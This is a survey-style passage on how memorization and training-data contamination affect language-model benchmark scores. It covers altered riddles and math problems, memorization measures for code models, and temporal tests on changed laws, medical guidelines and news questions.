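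Paraphrasing the questions gives some indication of which kind of memory a model is using. A model that relies on exact wording should do better on the original than on any of several paraphrases. In *Brittlebench*, paraphrasing lowered most models' scores by less than a point, so their scores on those benchmarks probably depend little on exact wording. GPT-5's score fell by 5.7 points, which could reflect reliance on exact wording but could also have other causes, including the minimal reasoning setting.

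Ashury-Tahan and colleagues make a similar argument. They found few cases in which a model did well on the original and badly on its paraphrases, and concluded that there was little contamination. The evidence is weak because their one paraphrase per dataset was an alternative prompt template, so the questions themselves apparently kept their wording. Even a test that reworded the questions would miss the kind of contamination that Spiesberger and colleagues studied, in which the model trains on reworded duplicates.

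Memorization can also make a model seem to read carefully. One of Jia and Liang's paragraphs says that John Elway won Super Bowl XXXIII at the age of 38, and the added sentence mentions a quarterback named Jeff Dean and a "Champ Bowl". The systems of 2017 had to find the answer in the paragraph, and one of them answered "Jeff Dean". A current model has very likely trained on many texts about Elway and could answer correctly without reading the paragraph. To find out whether the model uses the paragraph, a tester has to change the fact in it so that the right answer changes too.

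## Altering familiar problems so that the remembered answer is wrong

If an edit changes the right answer to a familiar problem, a model that repeats the answer it remembers will be wrong. The tester can often recognize this mistake because it matches the old answer. A paraphrase is a weaker test of recall, since a model that has memorized the idea of a problem rather than just its wording can still pass.

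### Four versions of one puzzle

A tester can change the wording of a known problem, its answer, both or neither. The table shows these four cases for a riddle used in *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026). The reciting model gives its stored answer whenever a question looks familiar, and the reasoning model works from the question as written.

| | Answer kept | Answer changed |
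|---|---|---|
| **Wording kept** | A cowboy rides into town on Friday, spends three days there and leaves on Friday. How? (The horse's name is Friday.) Reciting model: right. Reasoning model: right if it finds the trick. | The same text, except that the cowboy leaves on Monday. (Three days after Friday is Monday.) Reciting model: wrong, because it still talks about the horse. Reasoning model: right. |
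| **Wording changed** | A ranch hand reaches a village on Friday, sleeps there three nights and departs on Friday. How? (The horse again.) Reciting model: right if it stored the idea, wrong if it stored only the words. Reasoning model: right if it finds the trick. | The ranch hand departs on Monday. (Three days have passed.) Reciting model: no stored answer if it stored only the words, wrong if it stored the idea. Reasoning model: right. |

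The altered problem in which a cowboy leaves on Monday distinguishes the two models best. Replacing the cowboy with a ranch hand gives a useful control, because the question stays the same but the familiar text is gone. If a model answers the ranch-hand version correctly but the cowboy version wrongly, the altered problem itself was not too hard for it.

In 2020, Gardner and colleagues turned small answer-changing edits into a general method called contrast sets. A dataset's creators make minimal edits to its test items by hand, usually to change the correct label. A model gets credit for a set only if it answers every version of the item correctly. This matters because a model that treats every question as a trick would get the original riddles right and the altered ones wrong, so it would average 50% without getting credit for any pair.

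### Riddles without the trick

Fascendini and colleagues collected 30 riddles from the internet and removed the trick from each by changing a few words. They gave both versions to nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, ten times each and with extended reasoning switched off. The models averaged 84.9% on the riddles and 50.7% on the altered versions. If models got credit only for answering both versions of a riddle correctly, these averages imply a score between 36% and 51%.

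The study's main control was 100 people, who solved six items each. They scored 50.5% on the riddles and 80.5% on the altered versions, so the alterations made the problems easier, at least for people. Every model did worse on the altered versions than on the riddles, with Gemini 3.1 Pro showing the smallest drop. In 90.8% of the models' wrong answers to altered riddles, the model had looked for a trick.

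To check for memorization, Fascendini and colleagues gave each model the first 40% of a riddle and asked it to continue word for word. Models reproduced up to 43% of the riddles almost exactly. The better a model could reproduce a riddle, the more likely it was to solve it (odds ratio 1.43) and the less likely it was to solve the altered version (odds ratio 0.76). An odds ratio of 0.76 means the odds of a right answer fall by about a quarter for each one-unit increase in the memorization score.

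This is good evidence that memorization causes errors, because the same memorization is associated with success on the original riddle and failure on the altered one. But it is only a correlation. The most famous riddles may also be the most typical, so a model could answer as if there were a trick because of the question's style, without recalling the text.

### Changing the numbers, then the method

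The simplest such edit to a math problem changes its numbers. GSM-Symbolic (Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2024) turns school problems from the GSM8K benchmark into templates so that a program can vary the names and numbers. Functional MATH does the same for MATH, a set of American competition problems. Its creators reported that models up to GPT-4 lost 58% to 80% of their accuracy on the new versions, according to *MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025).

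In *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) both paraphrased school problems and changed one number in them. They tested three models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, using only questions that a model had answered correctly at least once in ten tries without writing out any reasoning. Such answers could well come from memory.

With reasoning allowed, the largest model, with 32 billion parameters, solved 99% of the English paraphrases in at least one of ten tries. When a number in the question was changed, the model gave the old answer at least once in ten tries for 20% of the questions, or 32% without reasoning. About a tenth of the number changes had accidentally left the answer the same, so perhaps half of the 20% were not errors. The paraphrase results alone would have suggested that the model hardly relied on memory, but the number-change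 results are consistent with some reliance on it.

New numbers make a stored answer wrong but leave the method intact. Huang and colleagues also wanted to know what happens when the method stops working. They took 279 problems from the hardest of MATH's five levels, 164 from its training split and 115 from its test split. Twelve doctoral students with a strong background in mathematics wrote two alterations of each problem, changing as little text as possible and always changing the answer:

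- The simple alteration can be solved by the same method as the original.
- The hard alteration cannot, and needs more difficult skills. For instance, it may raise the degree of a polynomial or remove a symmetry that the old solution relied on.

A second annotator checked every answer, and Huang and colleagues reviewed every problem where o1-mini's answer differed from the answer key. The models could not use tools such as a code interpreter, because a brute-force program solves many of the problems.

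| Model | Original | Simple alteration | Hard alteration |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% |
| o1-preview | 87.8% | 87.8% | 72.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 88.2% | 82.8% | 67.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 77.8% | 77.4% | 56.6% |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5% | 58.4% | 38.7% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 57.0% | 55.2% | 34.4% |
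| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 58.8% | 51.6% | 27.2% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 41.9% | 41.9% | 26.5% |
| NuminaMath 7B | 43.7% | 40.1% | 17.2% |
| Mathstral 7B | 36.6% | 36.2% | 14.7% |
| Phi-3.5 mini | 26.2% | 28.7% | 14.3% |
| DeepSeek-Math 7B | 37.3% | 33.3% | 13.6% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 27.6% | 27.6% | 11.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.6% | 31.5% | 10.0% |
| MAmmoTH2 8B | 12.9% | 17.9% | 7.5% |
| MetaMath 13B | 21.2% | 7.5% | 5.7% |

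Most models scored only slightly lower on the simple alterations than on the original problems, a much smaller drop than in the Functional MATH study. On the hard alterations, every model scored between 5 and 32 points lower than on the originals.

### What a fall in the score consists of

Let a be a model's score on the original problems and b its score on the altered ones. Let a₀ and b₀ be the scores it would have had without training on the originals. Then

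a − b = (a − a₀) + (a₀ − b₀) + (b₀ − b)

The term a − a₀ is how much memory raised the score on the originals, a₀ − b₀ is the difference in difficulty, and b₀ − b is how much memory lowered the score on the altered problems. Any of the three can make the score fall, but only a positive b₀ − b means that memory misled the model.

MATH-Perturb contains a rough control for this, because developers train on MATH's training split and are supposed to leave its test split alone. The score on problems from the test split can therefore stand in for a₀ and b₀. MetaMath 13B solved 32.3% of the originals from the training split and 5.2% of those from the test split. On the simple alterations it scored 7.3% and 7.8%. Its fall of 25 points on the training-split problems then consists of

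- 27.1 points of lost help from memory,
- −2.6 points for difficulty, meaning that the altered problems were slightly easier,
- 0.5 points of harm.

Nearly all of MetaMath's drop therefore came from no longer being able to recall the answers, and remembering the original problems did almost no harm. In Llama 3.1 8B, remembering them still helped. The model scored 35.4% on simple alterations of problems from the training split and 26.1% on simple alterations of problems from the test split, presumably because it had learned methods that still worked with new numbers.

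On the hard alterations, however, 12 of the 18 models did better on alterations of problems they had trained on than on alterations of test problems. They should have done worse if memory of a particular original misled them. For o1-mini, the same calculation attributes more than the whole fall to difficulty. The estimate is crude because the splits may differ in difficulty, and models may also have trained on the test split, which has been public since 2021. A method learned from hundreds of similar problems would also affect both splits equally, so the calculation would count the harm from it as difficulty.

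Greater difficulty could produce drops this large. *RIDE* (2025) describes competition problems altered to make them harder, on which the models lost an average of 21.7% of their accuracy. On the hard alterations in MATH-Perturb, o1-mini lost 17% of its accuracy and GPT-4o lost 41%.

### Tracing errors to a method that no longer fits

Huang and colleagues therefore read the models' incorrect solutions. When a model failed the hard alteration of a problem but had solved the original or the simple alteration, they compared its solutions to the different versions.

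In one original problem, three people are chosen at random from ten around a table, and the task is to find the probability that they sit in consecutive seats, which is 1/12. In the hard alteration, the three present in a set order, and the first presenter must sit next to the second and the second next to the third. The second presenter must therefore sit in the middle, which happens in a third of the cases where the three sit consecutively, so the answer is 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reasoned that all three must sit consecutively and answered 1/12. It was right in half of 20 repeated attempts, and 30% of its mistakes were of this kind.

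Another original problem asks for all integer values of n that satisfy an equation. The altered version changes the equation and asks for only the smallest value. In a quarter of its attempts, o1-mini solved the new equation correctly but answered with both solutions, 10 and 13, instead of just 10.

Huang and colleagues examined 20 errors from each model and estimated that memorization caused eight of o1-mini's (40%) and five of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's (25%). With so few cases, the percentages are very uncertain. Deciding what caused an error also takes judgement, because someone who has never seen the original seating problem might also overlook the order, and someone in a hurry might list every solution when asked for the smallest.

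All but three models gave the original problem's final answer in fewer than 10% of their errors, and the models almost never copied an original solution outright. If they were relying on memory, they mostly recalled an approach or an assumption. A tester who only counts original answers would miss this kind of recall.

Huang and colleagues also put the original problem and its solution into the prompt, so that the model had the old method available. This raised nearly all the models' scores on the simple alterations. On the hard ones, it helped the larger models solve many problems they had missed, but it also made them fail almost as many that they had solved. The net gain was under five points for most models. This is firmer evidence than reading the models' errors, because the problems stayed the same and only the availability of the old solution changed.

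### When the altered question looks like a mistake

Altering a problem can also violate a reasonable expectation about what the question means. In *PHANTOM RECALL*, Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) took 25 well-known logic puzzles and wrote 149 variants by hand, often making the puzzle trivial. They describe the 11 tested models as nearly perfect on the original puzzles. On the variants, human graders gave o3 59.7%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 58.4%, Claude Sonnet 4 54.4%, Gemini 2.5 Flash 48.3%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 46.3% and GPT-4o 29.5%. Five smaller open models scored between 22.1% (Mistral 7B) and 49.7% (Qwen 2.5 7B).

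The term "phantom recall" refers to a solution that fits a famous puzzle but not the altered version given to the model. In a well-known riddle, a condemned man can safely choose a room of lions that have not eaten for three years, because they must be dead. When the riddle was changed to three days, one model still chose the lions and explained that they would be dead or very weak.

Another variant has three ants on the corners of a triangle "randomly pick the clockwise direction" and asks for the probability that any two collide. The answer key gives 0, because all the ants walk the same way. The models answered 3/4, which is correct for the original problem, where each ant picks a direction at random. But the altered wording is contradictory, since a random choice needs more than one option, and one model explicitly treated the phrase as "randomly pick a direction". Many people would make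 the same correction, so the model may have recalled the original problem, corrected an apparent typo, or both.

To reduce ambiguity, Mukhopadhyay and colleagues revised a puzzle when a model found a valid answer they had not intended, and they rewrote 43 open-ended variants as questions with a limited choice of answers. They also tried a prompt that forbade memorized solutions and unstated "standard" interpretations. This raised the open models' scores by 4.7 to 10.1 points, so most of the errors remained. The prompt also included instructions to read the problem twice and check the work, which could account for some of the gain.

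Their classification of errors divides each solution into steps, and each step into a premise and a conclusion:

| Class | Premise | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Logically sound step | Right | Right |
| Deductive failure | Right | Wrong |
| Compounded failure | Wrong | Wrong |
| Fortuitous correctness | Wrong | Right |
| Declarative statement | Restates a clue or earlier finding | None |

Wrong premises get a further label, such as misstating a clue, adding an unsupported assumption or carrying over an earlier error, and so do wrong conclusions, such as failing to rule out an impossible option. In solutions by the five open models, 46 to 51% of the steps were sound and roughly 25 to 35% were deductive or compounded failures. None of the classes records whether a faulty step came from the original puzzle. "Unsupported assumption" would cover both the dead lions and a mistake unrelated to memory,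 so the classification cannot show how common phantom recall is.

The human solvers in Fascendini and colleagues' study are a better control for odd questions, because some of the altered riddles in that study are odd too. One describes a boat full of people, with more than one person on board, and asks how that is possible. People mostly took such questions literally. Fascendini and colleagues acknowledge that a model may reasonably infer a trick if such questions were almost always riddles in its training data, but they argue that it has still failed to check whether this one contains a trick. That seems right for the cowboy question, where the text is clear, but not for the one about the ants.

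### More memorization, same test

Giving the same test to models that differ mainly in how much they have memorized, as Zhang and Emami did, avoids the problem of difficulty. Ruan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 100,000 solved mathematics problems using LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. They treated the model after three passes over the data as normal and the model after ten passes as over-memorized.

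The over-memorized model had nearly the same ordinary test accuracy as the other model, but its perplexity on the reference solutions of the GSM8K test was more than four times as high, meaning that it gave those solutions a much lower probability. Most problems can be solved in several ways. Ruan and colleagues think that the over-memorized model strongly favored particular methods, which often still led to the right answer, and gave the others very low probability.

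| Test | Normal | Over-memorized |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (in-distribution) | 75.6% | 76.4% |
| MATH (in-distribution) | 28.9% | 28.5% |
| GSM8K with an added opening sentence, average of four | 74.1% | 72.4% |
| SVAMP (OOD) | 77.1% | 75.3% |
| ASDiv (OOD) | 81.7% | 79.1% |
| MAWPS (OOD) | 89.7% | 89.6% |
| TabMWP (OOD) | 67.1% | 63.6% |
| Minerva (OOD) | 27.4% | 29.2% |
| MMLU-STEM (OOD) | 17.9% | 12.0% |
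| Average of the six OOD tests | 60.2% | 58.1% |

Adding neutral sentences, such as a promise to tackle the problem step by step, lowered the normal model's score by 1.5 points and the over-memorized model's by 4.0.

The OOD gap of 2.1 points is less reliable than it looks. Both models scored well below the 25% expected from guessing on MMLU's four-option questions, probably because they failed to answer in the required form. Without MMLU-STEM, the gap shrinks to 1.2 points. Ten passes may also have changed the model in other ways. Still, five of the six OOD tests show a gap in the same direction. Ordinary accuracy did not reveal the damage, and a developer choosing the version with the best GSM8K score would have chosen the over-memorized one.

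Averaging the weight changes of the two versions gave a model that beat both, with 78.5% on GSM8K and an OOD average of 61.4%.

None of these tests changes the answer to a familiar problem. Running both versions of the model on MATH-Perturb would show whether extra memorization makes a model more likely to apply a familiar method to problems where it no longer works. Both versions would get the same altered problems, so there would be no need to guess how difficult the alterations are.

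### Memorization advantage in code models

For code, Djiré, Barr and colleagues (2026), in *Learned or Memorized?*, tried to detect memorization using only edits that keep the answer. They define a model's memorization advantage as the difference between its performance on data it has seen and on similar data it has not:

advantage = |p(y | x) − p(y | x′)|

Here x is a training input, y its continuation, and x′ a similar unseen input. Since they did not know what the models had trained on, they measured sensitivity to edits instead:

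1. Alter each benchmark item in increasingly strong steps, by paraphrasing instructions or renaming variables in code.
2. Ask the model for three answers to each version, and average their quality.
3. Take the largest drop in quality between one step and the next.

The assumption is that when the input changes, quality drops abruptly if the model memorized the solution and gradually if it understood it. Sensitivity is the largest drop from one step to the next. It is 0.8 if quality goes 0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, but only 0.2 if quality goes 0.9, 0.7, 0.5, 0.3, 0.1, although the total loss is the same.

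Djiré and colleagues applied this measure to 19 benchmarks and eight open models with 7 to 33 billion parameters. Most scores for writing code were below 0.4, but StarCoder reached about 0.8 on APPS, a collection of programming problems. They report that StarCoder's training data includes both APPS and CodeContest, another of the benchmarks. The measure therefore appears to have found real contamination on APPS, but StarCoder's sensitivity did not stand out on CodeContest.

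Djiré and colleagues point out that a model may be highly sensitive to alterations because it lacks the knowledge to solve the altered item, rather than because it memorized the original. All the models had sensitivity scores of 0.4 to 0.7 when writing tests for programs, perhaps because that task is harder.

Low sensitivity is also hard to interpret. Sensitivity was 0.2 to 0.4 on Defects4J, a set of bugs from real Java projects, and below 0.1 on CVEFixes, a set of security patches. Many researchers suspect that models have trained on both datasets, but Djiré and colleagues take the low sensitivity as a sign of generalization. They also mention the possibility that a model trained on very many copies of an item may tolerate small changes to it, which would be memorization that survives a paraphrase. Changing a constant or a loop boundary so that the correct output changes would help to distinguish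 these explanations, but Djiré and colleagues leave such edits to future work.

### The size of the effect in 2026 models

MATH-Perturb and PHANTOM RECALL tested models from 2024 and the first half of 2025, so they do not show how far current models' scores fall. Fascendini and colleagues found an average fall of 34 points in newer models, but with extended reasoning switched off. Reasoning probably makes a large difference. In PHANTOM RECALL, the reasoning model o3 solved 48 variants that GPT-4o missed and missed only three that GPT-4o solved. Liu and colleagues also found that writing out the reasoning made models give the old answer less often.

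Some failures persist on harder problems. Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *AIMO Interpretability Challenge*, altered olympiad problems and give examples in which strong models failed. Qwen3.5 solved one problem in every attempt, but when mathematicians made the problem unsolvable, it correctly responded that there was no answer in 10% of attempts. On another problem, rephrasing alone lowered GPT-5.2's accuracy from 100% to 60%. Štefánik and colleagues chose these examples to show that such failures exist, so they don't indicate the average effect of altering a problem. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026), which changed only the form of mathematics problems, reports average losses of just 3% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

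Small losses of that kind do not rule out large losses on edits that change the answer, as Liu and colleagues' results show on a smaller scale. Anyone choosing a current model should therefore test it on pairs of original and altered problems, with the reasoning setting they plan to use. The test should also include reworded versions of the altered problems, to check that the altered problems are not simply harder than the originals.

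## Testing on text written after the training data

The correct answer to a question can also change over time, as when a parliament amends a law or doctors revise a guideline. A model that repeats the answer it learned is then wrong, just as it is when it gives the original solution to an altered riddle. Temporal tests measure this kind of error, as well as how well a model handles new names, words and events in text written after its training data.

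### Setting up a test by date

A tester can proceed as follows:

1. Date every item. An item often has more than one date, since a question written in 2020 may be about an article from 2012. The date to use is that of the facts or the text on which the answer depends.
2. Split the items by date, with a boundary at the model's knowledge cutoff.
3. Keep the task the same in every period, including the source, the question format, the prompt, the scoring rule and the mix of right answers.
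4. Check the difficulty by giving the same items to a model whose training data covers the later period. If that model also does worse on the later items, they are harder for some reason other than being new to the model.
5. State the relevant date in the prompt wherever the answer depends on it.
6. Report a score for each period, with the number of items behind it.

A lower score on later text can come from new words and topics, new facts, or changed answers. New words make a text harder to predict, but a reader can often still work out the right answer. New facts, such as the winner of an election held after the cutoff, are missing from the training data, so the model can only guess or decline to answer. When an answer has changed, the model has learned one that is no longer true. For example, *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models* (2026)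 reports that the 2025 guideline of the European Association of Urology dropped its recommendations of the cancer drug sacituzumab govitecan after the drug lost its US approval for urothelial cancer.

### How quickly predictions age

Lazaridou, Kuncoro and colleagues (2021), in *Mind the Gap*, trained pairs of small language models on equal amounts of text. In each pair, one model was trained only on text from before October 2017, while the control was trained on more recent text, including some from 2018 and 2019. Both models predicted the same 24,000 documents from those two years. Comparing the two models month by month removes the effect of differences in difficulty between months, such as longer documents in some months.

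| Test documents | Perplexity, control | Perplexity, older text only | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| News (WMT) | 21.11 | 22.45 | 6.3% |
| News (a larger collection) | 18.38 | 21.33 | 16.0% |
| Scientific abstracts | 21.38 | 23.07 | 7.9% |

The differences widened over the two years. Their size depends partly on how much recent text the control model was trained on. In the larger news collection, 35% of the control's training data came from the test period, compared with 6% for WMT.

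The older models' performance fell most on proper nouns and numbers, and fell more on politics and sport than on lifestyle topics. Lazaridou and colleagues also looked at 287 words that were new or had become at least five times as common, such as "Novichok". On WMT news, the older model's perplexity was 110 for these words and 22 overall. It was 695 for the first mention of such a word in a document and 76 for the second, if the first was still in the model's context window. A model can thus copy a new word from earlier in the text, so new vocabulary matters less when the prompt introduces it.

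A model with 448 million parameters predicted text better overall than one with 287 million, but its predictions worsened just as fast as the text got newer. By the end of 2019, the smaller model trained on recent data predicted better than the larger one.

When models had to answer 438 questions from memory about who held a government office in 2019, their accuracy was substantially lower the earlier their training data ended. But on questions about 2009 news articles, which were included in the prompt, a model trained on text up to the end of 2008 and one trained on text up to the end of 2009 both had an F1 score of 0.47.

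### Excess loss from year to year

Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, made similar comparisons over up to 13 years of web text. For each year in three large web collections, they trained a model with 411 million parameters on about 8 billion tokens from that year alone. They then tested every model on every year of the same collection and computed

excess loss = L(s, t) − L(t, t)

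A model trained on text from year s has loss L(s, t) on text from year t, where the loss is the logarithm of the perplexity. Subtracting L(t, t) from L(s, t) removes the effect of how predictable the text from year t is.

Suppose that a model trained on 2014 text has a loss of 3.10 on text from 2014 and 3.05 on text from 2020, while a model trained on 2020 text has losses of 3.16 and 2.95. On the 2020 text, the 2014 model's excess loss over the 2020 model is 3.05 − 2.95 = 0.10, which means that its perplexity is about 11% higher. On the 2014 text, the 2020 model's excess loss over the 2014 model is 3.16 − 3.10 = 0.06. Both models have a lower loss on the later text, which is realistic because Thomas and colleagues found that web text became more compressible over the years.

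In all three collections, excess loss grew smoothly with the number of years between the training and test text. It was also larger when the training year came before the test year, as in the example. This matters because people use models on text that is newer than the training data.

Thomas and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to time running in one direction. A more specific explanation is that the later model has probably trained on some of the earlier text. The years are when a program collected the web pages, so a collection from 2020 still includes pages written in 2014, but one from 2014 cannot include pages written in 2020.

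The way the pages were collected also changed in 2017, when Common Crawl, the organization that supplies the raw pages, widened its coverage. The number of websites in the three collections doubled or tripled, and the mix of subjects changed more sharply that year than in any other. Some of the measured shift therefore reflects which sites the crawler visited rather than how people wrote.

### Which past scores predict the next one

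Thomas and colleagues then asked how well a model's past scores predict its score on newer items. They tested 19 open models, counting six Qwen3 models twice, once with step-by-step reasoning and once without. The 12 datasets had items dated between 1999 and 2025 and covered tasks such as classifying patents, answering medical questions and rating software vulnerabilities.

Suppose a model scored 60%, 62%, 66% and 70% on the items from four successive years, and then 71% on those from the fifth. Predicting the fifth score from the average of the first four gives 64.5%, which is 6.5 points too low. Using the fourth score as the prediction gives an error of one point. The table shows the mean error, in percentage points, of several such prediction methods. Exponential smoothing averages the earlier scores, with more weight on recent ones, and Chronos-2 is a general-purpose forecasting model.

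| Prediction | Next year | Next month | Next month, LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all past scores | 3.1 | 2.2 | 15.5 |
| Latest score | 2.0 | 1.7 | 8.5 |
| Exponential smoothing | 2.1 | 1.4 | 9.1 |
| Chronos-2 | 1.9 | 1.3 | 8.8 |

For yearly scores, using the latest score instead of the average cut the mean error by about a third. That is only one percentage point, but a point can change which of two similar models ranks higher. For monthly scores, smoothing worked better than using the latest score, probably because a single month has fewer items, which makes its score noisier.

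The gain was much larger on LiveCodeBench, a benchmark that keeps adding new programming problems. Its public results cover 28 models and 1,055 problems from May 2023 to April 2025. If a model trained on the earlier problems, its score can fall at its knowledge cutoff, which would make old scores misleading. But when Thomas and colleagues used only months after each model's cutoff, the latest score still had a 39% smaller error than the average. Something besides training on the problems must also have moved the scores, perhaps a change in the problems' difficulty.

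Old scores can also lead to the wrong choice of model. The worst case in the study by Thomas and colleagues was a task of sorting scientific papers by subject. Choosing by the average of past scores meant picking Llama 3.1 70B for all 11 years they tried to predict, but Qwen3 32B with reasoning was best in 10 of them. Overall, choosing by the latest yearly score or by Chronos-2 instead roughly halved the number of choices that lost more than two points of accuracy.

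The latest monthly score predicted the models' scores better than the average did, but it was worse for picking the best model. Most of its advantage came from errors shared by all the models, such as when a month's items are unusually hard, and these don't affect the ranking. Without them, its advantage shrank from 20% to 3%. A full year of recent results, or a forecast such as Chronos-2's, is therefore a better basis for choosing a model than a single month.

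Later items are not always harder. Thomas and colleagues also tested two versions of GPT-5.6, Sol and Luna, without tools or reasoning. Both did worse on later items in SCIDOCA, where a model must identify the paper a scientific citation refers to, and better on later items in StreamingQA, a set of questions about news from 2007 to 2020. On SCIDOCA, the model chooses from the citing paper's full reference list, so the task would get harder if newer papers have longer lists. On StreamingQA, the model may have memorized recent news better because the web contains more text about it.

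The StreamingQA articles, like several of the other datasets, also date from before the models' training cutoff. The study therefore shows that scores drift with the date of the items even within the training period. A drop after the cutoff could be part of the same drift, so testers should also report scores for several periods before the cutoff.

### When the remembered answer has expired

A memorized fact still helps a model answer later questions as long as it remains true. If the fact has changed, the model's memory gives the outdated answer, and the model can do worse than it would by guessing.

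Prior, Schultz and Grabmair (2026), in *Asking For An Old Friend*, tested this with 312 questions about German statutes. Gemini 3 Pro wrote the questions, and legal experts accepted fewer than half of its drafts. For 115 of the 312, the law changed after November 2024, by which time the tested models' training data had ended. In one, a landlord gives notice in February 2025 and the tenant objects by email. The law required a handwritten signature for this objection until January 2025, when an email became enough.

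The remaining questions are about events governed by an earlier version of the law. In one, a police officer orders a blood sample from a driver in March 2017 without asking the judge on duty. This was unlawful at the time, but a rule that took effect in August 2017 allows it. A model that answers from its memory of the newer rule would therefore get the question wrong.

The table gives the share of answers whose legal conclusion was fully correct. The last three rows cover 113 questions whose answers depend on a single provision.

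| Model | Which law applies | No tools | Web search | Retrieval by date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Newer than the cutoff | 40.0% | 47.0% | 83.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Newer than the cutoff | 24.3% | 63.5% | 87.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | An earlier version | 49.6% | 46.9% | 72.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | An earlier version | 35.4% | 63.7% | 78.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | An earlier version | 37.2% | 39.8% | 50.4% |

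Guessing would be right about half the time on the many questions that have only two possible conclusions, such as lawful or unlawful. GPT-5.1 answered every question about newer law and was right on 40%. A model that applies the old rule would be expected to score below chance, because the experts rejected questions on which the old and new law lead to the same result. Without tools, neither GPT-5.1 nor Claude Sonnet 3.7 gave any answer on newer law with fully correct reasoning.

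The scores without tools probably understate how much some models have memorized. The models were instructed to rely only on the legal texts provided and to decline if these were insufficient, but without tools they received no texts. Claude Sonnet 3.7 declined 22 of the 115 questions, as instructed, and these refusals seem to have lowered its score.

Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, ran a comparable test with 721 multiple-choice questions about clinical guidelines that medical societies had revised. The options were the current recommendation, an outdated one, two that were invented by a language model and had never been right, and "I don't know". GPT-5 chose the current recommendation 70.7% of the time, the outdated one 15.1% and an invented one 2.9%. If it had picked its wrong answers at random, it would have chosen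 the invented options twice as often as the outdated one, but it chose them only a fifth as often. For Llama 3.1 8B, the shares were 54.9%, 25.3% and 14.0%. Memory of old guidelines probably explains most of the preference for outdated recommendations over invented ones, though a recommendation that was once official may also look more plausible.

The models' accuracy fell steadily as the guidelines became more recent, with no sharp drop at the training cutoff. Guan and colleagues suggest that older guidelines appear more often in training data because more texts cite them. This fits the earlier finding that models' answers to factual questions tend to follow frequencies in their training data.

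Outdated knowledge does not fully explain the models' errors. When Guan and colleagues asked what an earlier version of a guideline recommended, the models were only 25 to 54% as accurate as they were on the current version. They often could not match a recommendation to its year.

Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025), in *Facts Fade Fast*, found that eight models gave the outdated answer to between 32% and 41% of 512 medical questions whose answers had changed. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a model guessing at random among the three possible answers would give the outdated one a third of the time. They also searched the training data of OLMo 2, one of the eight models, and found more mentions of older medical reviews than of recent ones. This finding is more informative, and it supports Guan and colleagues' explanation.

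### Accuracy and refusals on RealTime QA

When asked about events after its training cutoff, a model without tools can usually do no better than say it doesn't know. Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, tested whether models still do this after being trained to reason step by step. They used RealTime QA, which regularly adds questions about the news. They compared questions from 2023, which was within every model's training period, with questions from August to December 2025, which was after it. Each prompt gave the question's date and asked for an exact answer.

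The table averages their results for 15 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. "Exact" means the response was the right answer and nothing else. "Any form" also counts responses that contained the right answer among other words.

| Training | Exact, 2023 | Exact, 2025 | Any form, 2023 | Any form, 2025 | Refused, 2023 | Refused, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary instruction tuning | 6.3% | 5.2% | 15.0% | 14.3% | 12.4% | 24.5% |
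| Fine-tuning on written-out reasoning | 0% | 0% | 8.6% | 9.1% | 73.5% | 77.4% |
| Reinforcement learning | 6.4% | 3.8% | 12.1% | 11.7% | 7.0% | 16.7% |
| Imitation of a stronger reasoning model | 0.7% | 0.7% | 13.5% | 14.6% | 5.0% | 8.2% |

The models trained with reinforcement learning scored noticeably worse on the later questions when only exact answers counted, but scores for the two periods differed by about a point or less in every group when correct answers were accepted in any form. The stricter scoring mostly measured whether a model followed the instruction to give only the answer.

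Surprisingly, accuracy hardly fell on events that happened after the models' training data was collected. These small models scored so low on the 2023 questions that they had apparently memorized little of that year's news. Some of the later questions can also be guessed, such as which illness could be more severe in the US because of a new virus variant and low vaccination rates. The test therefore shows little about how memorization affects accuracy, and larger models could give a different result.

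The refusal rates are more useful. The instruction-tuned models refused twice as often on the 2025 questions as on those from 2023, so their refusals depended partly on whether they could answer. Training on a stronger model's reasoning largely removed these refusals. Llama 3.1 8B refused 37.0% of the 2025 questions before such training and 6.5% after it, and for Qwen2.5 14B the rate fell from 24.3% to 0.4%. The models fine-tuned on written-out reasoning refused about three quarters of the questions from each period, so their high rate on the 2025 questions is not evidence that the later date affected their refusals. Detecting such an effect requires comparing the periods, so a temporal test should report refusals for each period as well as accuracy.

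### How search and retrieval change the test

A temporal test of a model without tools measures what the model can recall from training and whether it can detect the limits of that recall. If the prompt contains the current law or guideline, the test measures reading comprehension instead. If the model can run searches, its score also depends on what they return.

In Prior and colleagues' test on German statutes, the retrieval program extracted the date from the question and searched only the provisions in force on that date. Web search had no such filter, and scores with it were 20 to 24 points lower for events before late October 2014 than for later ones, probably because search engines tend to return the current version of a law. Scores without tools did not differ significantly between older and more recent events. A model that searches the web to make up for outdated training data can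 therefore get a version of the law that is too recent for the question. In Guan and colleagues' medical test, the effect of search tools on accuracy ranged from a 3% loss to a 14% gain.

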